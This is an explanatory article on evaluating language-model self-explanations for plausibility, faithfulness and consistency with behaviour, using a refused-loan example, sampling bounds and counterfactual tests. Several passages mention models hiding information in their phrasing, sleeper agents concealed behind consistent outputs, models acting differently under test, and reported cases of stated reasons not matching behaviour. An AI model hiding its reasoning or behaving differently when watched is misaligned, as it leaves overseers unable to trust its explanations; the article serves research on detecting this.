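# Verifiably consistent reasoning: judging AI explanations by plausibility, faithfulness and consistency with behaviour

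## What it means for an explanation to be plausible, faithful or consistent

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It has learned from a very large body of existing writing how likely each piece is to follow the ones before it, and it answers a question by continuing the text that contains the question. Doctors, lawyers and lenders who consult an LLM often want a reason along with the answer, and the model can generate one the same way. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call this a self-explanation. It may be a series of steps leading to the answer, a list of the input words that mattered most, or a change to the input that would have produced a different answer.

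A model's explanation of its own answer may be worth very little, because the model learned from text in which people justify themselves and can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason contributed to the answer. Researchers therefore judge explanations by several standards. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the answer. Consistency is how well its implications match the model's behaviour on other inputs. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the three as orthogonal, meaning that a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another.

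Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer also matters. In a chain of thought, the reasoning comes first, and the model produces its answer from text that includes that reasoning. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and so cannot have caused it. For this reason, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, expected chains of thought to reveal more about a model's decisions, but they found no substantial advantage when they compared the two in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

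Checking an explanation against a model's behaviour requires further inputs, usually counterfactual ones. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original, such as the same patient record with a different age or the same sentence with one word added. It shows whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The most widely used definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system in which one component makes a decision and a second, trained on explanations written by people, produces text to accompany it. The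 second component learns to produce text that resembles human explanations, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the first component made the decision. This is dangerous when readers cannot tell the difference. For example, a judge may see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, and believe the account. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, because the account has legal consequences.

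Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not have needed it. The ratings measure only plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input to explain its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), accordingly treats utility, or help towards a user's goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

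Faithfulness is harder to pin down, since nobody has an agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or of when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing them all:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
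- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The first assumption connects faithfulness with behaviour. If it holds, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own must be unfaithful. But it is a strong assumption. Two programs can sort a list of names into the same order by different procedures, and an accurate description of one procedure would be false of the other.

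Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will differ from the process on some inputs. A determined critic can always find such a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Only the model itself would be a lossless description. Chen, Zhong and colleagues note that a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are perfectly faithful by definition but almost useless to a human reader. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, make the same point about writing out the whole computation.

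Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring faithfulness by degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for one group of similar inputs but not another. They left the exact measure to others. Matton and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Walk the Talk?*. For each concept in a question, they compare its effect on the model's answers with the effect implied by the model's explanations, and define faithfulness as the alignment between the two.

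### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

A chain of thought also raises the question of whether the answer depends on the reasoning written before it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decides. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, so that different reasoning could have led to a different answer. Only an explanation that precedes the answer can be causally faithful. A post-hoc explanation can still be true, just as a person can give an honest account of a decision after making it.

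Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the two separately. First, a capable model may not need written reasoning for an easy task, so its answer would stay the same if someone deleted the reasoning, even if the reasoning described the decision correctly. Second, an answer can depend on text that misinforms readers because it does not mean what it appears to mean. Words may drift from their ordinary sense during training, or the model may learn to hide information in its phrasing (steganography).

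### Consistency with behaviour

Let M(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let e be the explanation that comes with it. For another input x′, let e(x′) be the answer that the explanation implies. The explanation is consistent at x′ if M(x′) = e(x′). Many explanations imply no answer for many inputs, and consistency cannot be tested on those inputs. For example, "All birds can fly" implies an answer to "Can penguins fly?" but not to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" The consistency score is the share of testable inputs on which the two answers agree, from 0 to 1. Chen, Singh and colleagues use this measure, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues had earlier called simulation precision.

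An example from the earlier paper shows how a plausible explanation can fail. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The facts are right and the argument is coherent. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it is.

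The model supplies M(x′), but somebody has to infer e(x′) from the explanation, and readers differ. Chen, Zhong and colleagues gave annotators an explanation of why a monkey would not outlive a human, which compared their average lifespans, and then the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought the model would compare lifespans again, while others thought they could not infer its answer because the explanation did not mention turtles or sharks. To resolve this, the researchers decided that e(x′) exists only if the explanation logically entails an answer, with human common sense filling any gaps. By this standard, "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can. A model that wrongly treated pigs as non-omnivores would answer no and lose a point, although it had applied its stated rule correctly. The researchers accepted this flaw because finding out what a model believes for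 every test question would take too long. A consistency score therefore depends partly on how far the model and its readers share background beliefs.

The measure can also reward vague explanations. An explanation such as "the case as a whole was weak" entails almost nothing about other cases, so it can hardly ever be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute an explanation, since otherwise almost anything would pass as one. It also proposes giving an explanation credit in proportion to the number of counterfactual predictions it gets right, so a vague one would earn little. Chen, Zhong and colleagues pair their precision score with a generality score, which rises with the variety of inputs for which the explanation implies an answer.

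Researchers also use the word "consistency" for several other properties, and a model can have any of them without the one defined here.

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer on reruns. Models often choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an explanation correctly implies that a model will approve an application, and the model does so in nine runs out of ten. A test with a single run will count the explanation as wrong one time in ten. Researchers can avoid such false alarms by having the model choose the most probable piece at every step, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) do in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*.

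Consistency can also mean that a text does not contradict itself. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) defines "stance consistency" for outputs that contain reasoning, a final answer and sometimes a separate explanation. All the parts must support the same answer, or a later part must identify the step it rejects and justify the change. A reader can check this from a single output, but an entirely false explanation can pass if its parts agree.

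Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it supports its own answer over the opposite one. In their example, GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why it was deceptive. Both explanations relied on the large amount of positive language in the review. A reason that fits both verdicts equally well cannot explain the choice between them, and Zhao and Daumé count it as inconsistent and therefore unfaithful. Consistency with behaviour is different because it involves two inputs rather than two answers to one input.

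*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) measures how often different models reach the same answer when given the same chain of thought. Sharing the reasoning raised agreement, including agreement on wrong answers. This shows how the text influences other models, but it does not show whether the model that wrote the text behaves in line with it.

### A refused loan

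An explanation can meet some of the three standards and fail others, as an invented example shows. A bank asks a model whether to grant a loan to an applicant who earns 24,000 a year, and the model answers that it should refuse. Its explanation is, "I compared the applicant's income with the minimum of 30,000, and it falls short." Most people would find this reasonable. Whether it is also consistent and faithful depends on what actually led to the refusal. The table shows four possibilities, and a fifth in which the model gives a stranger reason.

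| What decides the answer | Stated reason | Plausible | Consistent | Faithful | What an outsider can find by running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's district | Income | Yes | No | No | That the reason is false |
| Occupation, which goes with income in the bank's records | Income | Yes | Yes, on real applications | No | That the reason is false, but only with artificial applications |
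| Another procedure with the same answers on every input | Income | Yes | Yes | No, as to the procedure | Nothing wrong |
| Income first, then district | Income | Yes | Depends on the reading | Yes, for this decision | A mismatch that looks like a false reason |
| The last digit of the postcode | The last digit of the postcode | No | Yes | Yes | That the answers follow the digit |

Suppose first that the applicant's district determines the model's decision. The explanation implies that the model will refuse anyone who earns less than 30,000. A tester submits the same application with an address in a wealthier district, and the model approves it. The explanation is plausible but inconsistent with the model's behaviour. The tester detected the inconsistency with one extra run and no access to the model's internals.

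Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a real case in which a model's explanation was inconsistent with its behaviour. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, the principle still implied continuing, but the model chose to swerve into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

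Consistent but unfaithful explanations are harder to detect. In the second row, the model uses only occupation, and in the bank's records everyone in certain occupations earns more than 30,000 and everyone else earns less. Every test with real applications will therefore be consistent with the explanation. To detect the unfaithfulness, a tester has to invent an applicant whose occupation and income do not match. Mayne and colleagues prefer real records for their own tests because invented inputs can be incoherent or irrelevant. That is a sound reason, but real records cannot show which of two facts the model uses if the two always occur together.

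No choice of inputs will reveal the problem in the third row, where the model never compares the income with a minimum. It might instead match each application against patterns from past decisions and happen to give exactly the results that a 30,000 minimum would. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue from possibilities like this that tests on outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model's answers and explanations can agree even if the parts of the model that produce them don't overlap, so they consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

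Siegel and colleagues disagree about the label. They argue that if changing part of the input changes the model's answers, the tester has learned that the reasoning process depends on that part and can check whether the explanation reflects this. The loan case partly supports each side. Tests on income can show that the refusal depends on income, as the explanation says, but they can't show that the model compared two numbers. On a graded view of faithfulness, the explanation is partly faithful because it correctly identifies income as a factor, though it is wrong about how the model used it.

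The fourth row casts doubt on the other half of Parcalabescu and Frank's claim, that consistency is necessary. Here the model does compare the income with the minimum, and it refuses at once if the income falls short. Only applicants who pass go on to a second check, on their district. The explanation is accurate for the original applicant. A tester now raises the income to 40,000, expects approval, and gets a refusal because of the district. This is not inconsistent under the strict rule of entailment, since an income above the minimum does not entail approval. But most readers take a reason to be what made the difference, and on that reading the explanation fails the test. A mismatch is good evidence of unfaithfulness only if the model handles both inputs in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg's second assumption supposes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) allows that a model could pass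 every behavioural test although its explanation never draws on the real cause, and that the reverse could also happen.

In the last row, the model refuses because the postcode ends in 7 and gives this as its reason. An outsider can confirm what the explanation implies by changing the digit and seeing the answer change. Most readers would still call the reason absurd, and a rater who scored explanations by how sensible they sound would score it below the false explanation about income. Developers commonly train models on ratings of this kind. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that the precision of explanations did not correlate with their plausibility, and concluded that training for human approval may not make explanations more precise.

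## Why check explanations against what a model does next

There is usually no independent record of how a language model reached an answer, and so no direct way to check its explanation. But anyone who can run the model can see what it does on other inputs. The argument for making consistency the goal draws on several authors and has four premises:

1. The process that produced a model's answer is usually unknown, so nobody can compare the explanation with it.
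2. People's approval of an explanation is not evidence that it describes the model.
3. Anyone who can run the model can observe what it does on other inputs.
4. Much of an explanation's use lies in predicting what the model will do.

If these claims hold, researchers who want useful, checkable explanations should aim for ones that agree with the model's behaviour. This practical argument shows only that consistency is testable and close to what many people want from an explanation, not that it makes an explanation true.

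The claim about unknown processes rests on the complexity of the systems. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, writes that the steps in some systems interact in too many ways for anyone to trace an output back to particular causes. Researchers have learned a good deal by looking inside models. But Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this would not by itself settle whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how much the parts of a model that produce its answers can differ from the parts that produce its explanations before the explanations count as unfaithful.

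*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people interpret an AI system's explanations by projecting their own beliefs onto the system, as they do with other people. Participants in its experiments expected the AI to be right most of the time. So a reader who would have refused a loan because of low income will find that reason natural, even if something else led the model to refuse. The explanations did affect what participants expected, since the theory matched their expectations better than a version that used only their prior beliefs. A reader's approval of an explanation might therefore give a little information about the model, but it depends heavily on what the reader already thinks.

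The philosopher John Zerilli, as Peters reports, defends the fourth premise. Zerilli holds that reasons of the kind people give one another are good enough for AI systems if they let us predict a system's outputs much better than chance. Zerilli proposes that they should do no worse than the explanations human decision-makers give. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also list disputing a decision and finding the fault behind an error as uses of explanations. A refused applicant may want to know whether the model overlooked a document, and predictions about other applicants would not help much. An engineer needs to know which part of the system went wrong.

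### Stated and hidden reasons

Turpin (2023), in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, makes a version of this argument about chains of thought. It followed experiments in which planted cues changed models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning. Turpin divides the reasons behind an answer into those stated in the chain of thought, which anyone can read, and those that led the model to write that chain of thought rather than a different one, which readers cannot see.

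Suppose a model with a libertarian bent is asked whether a minimum wage reduces employment. It picks an economic theory that favours a libertarian answer, applies the theory correctly and writes out every step. These steps give its stated reasons but omit a hidden one, the bent that led it to pick the theory. Turpin adds in a footnote that a model may also favour certain answers regardless of its written reasoning, especially if that reasoning does not single out one option.

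One remedy is to get the model to disclose its hidden reasons, which requires it to know what influences it and to report this truthfully. Turpin suspects that such self-knowledge has important limits. Turpin prefers the other remedy, which is to weaken the hidden reasons by getting the model to reason in the same way whatever the context, and suggests "explanation-consistency training" as one way to do it. Ordinary training scores each output separately, but this training would also compare outputs across inputs and penalise contradictions. A model that adjusts its reasoning to suit each case will eventually contradict itself, so the penalty should favour reasoning that does not depend on context.

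Suppose the bank's model from the earlier example refuses one applicant, explaining that nobody who earns less than 30,000 should get a loan. It then approves another who earns 25,000 and lives in a wealthy district, explaining that steady employment makes up for a low income. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own, but the two conflict. Penalising the conflict would encourage the model to stop using the district or to mention it in its explanations, and either would be an improvement. But the model could also avoid the penalty without improving, by writing explanations too vague to conflict with anything.

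Even successful training of this kind would leave some reasons hidden. A model that picks the same libertarian theory for every economic question never contradicts itself, and its stated reasoning does decide its answers, but readers don't learn why it chose that theory. The penalty acts only on influences that vary from case to case, so it would not remove a constant bias.

Turpin has two practical doubts. First, a judge who does not know a subject may be unable to tell whether two statements about it contradict each other. For example, a reader may notice that advice on two drugs conflicts only if they know that the drugs contain the same ingredient. Second, finding inputs that bring out a contradiction may take a hypothesis about why the model changes its answers. A tester may vary income, age and employment for weeks without suspecting that the bank's model uses the district, which one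 run could confirm. Experiments with planted cues avoid this problem because the experimenters know what they planted. Turpin accepts, however, that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Other researchers have since trained models along the lines of the proposal.

### How people hold one another to their reasons

People cannot inspect one another's brains either, and they often misreport their own reasons. Peters describes experiments by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some philosophers infer that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, and that it is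 unfair to demand more from an AI system than the after-the-fact reasons people accept from one another.

Peters replies that this overlooks what people do after they give a reason. Stating a reason commits them to it, and they then regulate their thinking and behaviour to fit, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. If a recruiter rejects a candidate for lack of work experience and soon afterwards hires someone with even less, colleagues will complain of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to the recruiter only some of the time. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can become true later, because the recruiter starts to act on it.

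Follow-up studies give this some support. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the false position as their own and argued for it, and the change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

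These results show commitment to a choice more clearly than commitment to a reason. If a participant praised a face for its smile, we could say that this reason guided later choices only if the participant also favoured smiling faces in new pairs. Peters's other evidence is indirect. Peters infers that people must live up to their stated reasons most of the time, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. Peters also accepts that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons through weakness of will, and in 2022 knew of no study that compared how well human and AI explanations predict decisions.

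AI explanation systems do not regulate anything in this way. In the common arrangement Peters has in mind, one program makes a decision and a second program works out a simple reason for it but cannot change the first. Suppose that a system for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the second program gives age as the reason because age is correlated with ethnicity in the records. Predictions based on age will fail in cases that don't fit that correlation, and will keep failing until a programmer corrects the explanation. Peters does not expect developers to let the second program control the first, because they use the complex system for its accuracy and forcing it to follow simple reasons would make it less accurate.

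Self-explanations are a slightly different case, because the same LLM produces the decision and the reason. An earlier explanation can influence later answers in the same conversation, because it is part of the text the model continues. But that influence doesn't carry over to the next applicant's case, which starts a new conversation. Turpin's training, which penalizes contradictions, would be a more lasting substitute for other people's criticism.

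Simon Myers and Nick Chater, of the universities of Oxford and Warwick, argue from human practice that an explanation creates expectations about what the speaker will say and do later, and that trust depends on the speaker meeting them (summarised in Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025, *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*). Someone who explains a choice of dinner with "I prefer sausages to poultry" should choose sausages next time. In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater and Myers argue that people get along despite giving false accounts of themselves because they question each other's accounts, asking what would have changed a decision and pointing out when today's answer conflicts with yesterday's. They recommend questioning AI systems in the same way.

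They also say that part of the comparison is weak because inferring reasoning from a justification is much less secure with an LLM than with a person. People share a kind of brain and a history, so one person's justification gives another at least some idea of the reasoning behind it. This difference makes checking more important, but it also means a tester cannot assume that a model will extend a reason to new cases as a person would.

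A departure from a stated reason can be justified. *Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI* gives the example of the sausage lover, who may eat turkey at Christmas because it is traditional. Dix and colleagues also imagine a man who praises the Fiat 500 for being small and later says he would like a Humvee, which is very large. He may have wanted a small car only because parking at work is difficult. New evidence may also have changed the decision, as when a doctor reads a new study or a developer trains a model on new data. A contradiction is therefore a reason to ask for a further explanation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) likewise treats contradictions as part of how people gradually correct their picture of a system, and not as failures in themselves. But an exception has to imply something about other cases too, or it could be used to excuse any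 answer. If the explanation from the bank's model is that a low income did not count against an applicant because they had savings, it should not count against other applicants with similar savings.

Dix and colleagues propose four ways for a system to deal with its past explanations. It can point out that a new decision departs from an earlier explanation, explain the departure, treat earlier explanations as constraints on new decisions, or turn each explanation into a rule that replaces the original model's judgement on similar inputs. The last two would provide the regulation that Peters found missing. But somebody would have to decide which inputs are similar enough, and what happens when two rules give different answers for the same input. A mistaken explanation would also shape later decisions.

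The title of *Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI* refers to a variant of a code-guessing game. In ordinary Mastermind, one player hides a row of coloured pegs, and the other makes guesses and receives a score for each. In the cheating version, the hider may change the pegs at any time, provided that the new arrangement fits every score given so far. The guesser can still rely on the scores, even though they describe no fixed secret, because each one limits what the hider can do later. An explanation could likewise be a good guide to a model's later decisions even if it described nothing that took place when the model made the original one.

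### What "verifiable" can mean

No tester can try every input, so a check on behaviour can only support a statistical conclusion. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, work out what conclusions are possible. They consider any system that gives an answer and an explanation for each input, and they define two measures:

- **Consistency**, in their narrower sense, is the probability that an input has the same answer as another input with the same explanation. If a program labels one photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to every other photograph for which it offers that explanation.
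- **Sufficiency** is the probability that an input has the same answer as another input whose explanation also applies to it. Any photograph with a zebra in it should then get the label "savannah", even if the program's explanation for that photograph mentions a baobab tree.

Both are averages over inputs drawn at random from a specified population. Sufficiency is closer to consistency as the previous section defined it, because it measures how often a stated reason carries over to other cases where it applies.

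Their most important result is that some explanations are impossible to verify. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". One system gives each input a unique explanation. Inputs with different answers never share an explanation, so both measures equal 1. Another system pairs each "yes" input with a "no" input and gives both the same explanation. Both measures equal 0.5, because every explanation fits one "yes" and one "no". A tester who draws a finite number of inputs at random has no chance of drawing both members of a pair. All the explanations in the sample will be different under either system, so the tester cannot tell whether the measures equal 1 or 0.5.

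A single explanation must cover many inputs, or there will be nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the score accurately grows in proportion to the number of different explanations. In one experiment, they used decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions, as both the model and its explanation, so the true score was 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate when there were 64 possible explanations, but with 2,048 the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. They also tried "explaining" a verdict on a film review by highlighting every word of the review. No two reviews were alike, so the estimate was 0, although the true score was 1.

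Making explanations coarser can make their consistency easier to estimate. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each feature of an input a number for its contribution to the answer. In theory it scores 1 for consistency in the narrower sense, but the exact numbers hardly ever repeat, so the estimate on census records was 0.02. It rose to 0.95 after Dasgupta and colleagues rounded the numbers to one decimal place. The same rounding left the estimate for a set of chess positions at 0, so the right amount of detail depends on the data.

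Almost every sentence an LLM writes to explain itself is unique, but a tester can still check whether a reason is sufficient if it applies to enough inputs, even if the model never repeats its wording. "Income below 30,000" applies to many applications, however the model phrases it. If a reason applies to one application in a hundred, a sample of 300 has only about a 5% chance of containing no other application to test it on. If it applies to one in ten thousand, the chance is about 97%. A vague reason is also hard to test, because nobody can say which applications it applies to.

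Suppose a tester draws 300 real applications at random, works out what the explanations imply for each, and finds that the model's answer agrees every time. If the explanations failed on at least 1% of applications, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

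The limit holds only for applications like those in the sample. Suppose the explanations always fail for one small district, which supplies one application in 200. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, well within the limit, even though the explanations are worthless to the people who live there. A sample of 300 also has about a 22% chance of including nobody from the district. The tester also can't replace the 300 applications with 300 variations on a single one, because the result would apply only to applications resembling that one.

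Dasgupta and colleagues found that even the ranking of explanation methods can change with the population. They divided census records into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors was the most consistent method in one group (0.934), and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.885). They advise testing an explanation method on the population it will be used on before adopting it.

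Verifiable consistency means that an outsider can put a limit on how often a model's explanations fail, with a stated level of confidence, for a stated population of inputs and version of the model. Testers with more time and money can establish more, and *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* similarly ties the quality of an explanation to the budget available for proving or refuting it.

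### Objections to the argument

Different processes can behave alike, as the loan example showed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, also notes this. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between an LLM predicting a human decision, offering a rationale for it and explaining it, and argues that each needs its own evidence. If the same is true of explanations of models, an account that helps people predict a model may still not explain it.

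Whether consistency with behaviour is enough depends on who wants the explanation. A tester can tell two processes apart by trying an input on which they give different answers. If there is no such input, applicants will get the same decisions from both. But consistency is not enough for an engineer, who will fix nothing by repairing the wrong part of a system, or for a court, which may care whether a system used ethnicity even if it would have reached the same decisions without it.

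An accurate account of the process can mislead people too. Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems in which one component highlights part of a text and another decides from the highlighted words alone. Researchers generally call such highlights faithful, because the second component received nothing else. But the first component could make the decision and pass it on in code, for example by highlighting commas for one answer and full stops for the other. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program on the positions of the highlights, without the words. For film reviews with two possible verdicts, it correctly predicted 69% of one system's decisions, compared with 50% by chance. This does not prove that the second component used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it. A reader would expect the answer to depend on what the highlighted words mean,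 and someone could test this by changing the words.

A further objection, from Parcalabescu and Frank, is that behavioural tests measure only self-consistency. They say such tests can miss "sleeper agents", models whose deceptive workings are hidden behind consistent outputs. They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and added their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that the answer and the explanation draw on. The results differed widely from test to test, so a claim that a model is consistent means little without the name of the test used.

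Supporters of verifiable consistency can accept nearly all of this. Their claim about behaviour is provisional because it rests on a sample, and the limit on the failure rate indicates how provisional it is. One clear failure refutes the claim that an explanation always holds, however many tests the model passed before.

Testing is harder when a model acts differently under test. Chater and Myers warn that a capable system could pass every check while deceiving the people who question it. Test statistics can't rule this out, because they are valid only if the model treats test inputs and real inputs alike. Testers can make the two harder to tell apart by drawing tests from real use and continuing them for as long as the model is in service. Chater and Myers recommend continuous questioning of this kind instead of checks that stop when a product is released. This is only a partial answer,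 because many of the most informative tests use invented inputs, such as an applicant whose income and occupation do not match, and a model might recognise them. Random tests are also poor at finding rare triggers. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

Finally, consistent reasons can be bad ones. A model that openly refused applicants by the last digit of their postcode would do very well on a consistency test. Consistency is still useful because it lets people challenge the rule that decided their case. If a bank's model doesn't follow its stated rule, the bank can drop the rule when an applicant objects and go on making the same decisions. Somebody still has to judge whether the rule is good, preferably before any training for consistency begins. That training would penalise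 a model that followed a bad rule in most cases but sensibly ignored it in a few, and the model could avoid the penalty by applying the bad rule to everyone.

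## Changing the input and asking the model again

The simplest way to check an explanation against a model's behaviour is to edit the input, run the model again and see whether the new answer fits. The bank's model failed a test of this kind when a tester changed an applicant's district. In general, there are five steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record its answer and explanation.
2. Work out what the explanation implies about another input.
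3. Edit the original input to create that case.
4. Submit it in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer and explanation cannot influence the new one.
5. Compare the new answer with the one the explanation implies.

Software can do most of this. The second step is the hard one because readers can disagree about what an explanation implies, and the tests below differ mainly in how they handle this step. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency applies to all of them.

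### Searching for contradictions

One approach is to look for two explanations that cannot both be true. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) built a program that does this in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They tested a neural network, much smaller than today's LLMs, on natural language inference. The network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Given the premise that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair, it answered that this entails "A guy is outside in the snow" and gave the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside."

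The search works backwards from the explanation. Camburu and colleagues first trained a second network to predict the hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. For each explanation from the original network, they generated statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into a different stock phrase. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". For each contradictory statement, the second network generated a hypothesis that might lead the original network to produce that statement, which they then tested. In the snowboarding case, the hypothesis was "The guy is outside". The original network labelled this a contradiction of the premise, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

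The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others had a small defect such as a repeated word. They therefore estimated that the search had found about 443 genuine cases, a success rate of 4.51%. The network may well contradict itself more often than that, because the program counted a contradiction only if it matched one of the prepared statements word for word. Camburu and colleagues also tried three times to find contradictions by reading through outputs and found none, so a manual check that finds nothing is weak evidence of consistency.

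A contradiction between two explanations can have more than one cause. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog and asked whether it shows an animal. The model answers yes, because there is a dog. When asked whether the same photograph shows a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. One of the explanations may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. But the model may also have recognised the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. In that case both explanations are faithful, and the fault lies in how the model processes images. Either way, the first explanation would have misled anyone who used it to predict the second answer.

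The method is hard to apply to current LLMs. The stock phrases came from the habits of the people who wrote the training explanations, and an LLM's explanations don't follow such patterns. Camburu and colleagues suggested training a model to write and recognise contradictions instead. Unusually, their network also had a separate component that chose the answer from the explanation alone, so contradictory explanations usually led to contradictory answers. An LLM might contradict itself in its explanations but not in its answers, or the reverse, so a tester would have to compare both.

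### Asking which words mattered

A tester can also ask for an explanation that has only one implication. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then list the words needed to classify it. They blacked out those words and asked for the classification again in a new session, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. If the model could still classify the text, the listed words were not necessary and the explanation failed the test.

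They tried two other forms of explanation, in which the model either blacked out the important words or made the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. For example, Meta's Llama 2 rejected a CV for a senior software engineering job. When asked to change at most five words so that it would accept the candidate, it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. It accepted the edited CV in a new session, so this explanation passed. Tests like this could expose discrimination. Madsen and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring system that counted membership of a chess club in a candidate's favour but membership of a women's chess club against them, so a truthful edit for that system would delete "women's".

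They tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now superseded, on four sets of texts. No form of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, minimal edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacking out words for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were reliable on simple questions about short stories and on an inference task, but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to that model's results. A model's good score on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how good its explanations will be on another.

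The test has several weaknesses. A long review may contain twenty words that each reveal the verdict. If the model lists only the five that influenced it most, it can still classify the review from the other fifteen, so the explanation fails. This failure is fair because the prompt asked for every word needed, but it does not show that the five words had no influence. A model could also pass every time by blacking out the whole text, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. And a model might answer "unknown" only because it sees that many words are blacked out. To rule that out, a tester can black out the same number of other words and check that the verdict stays the same.

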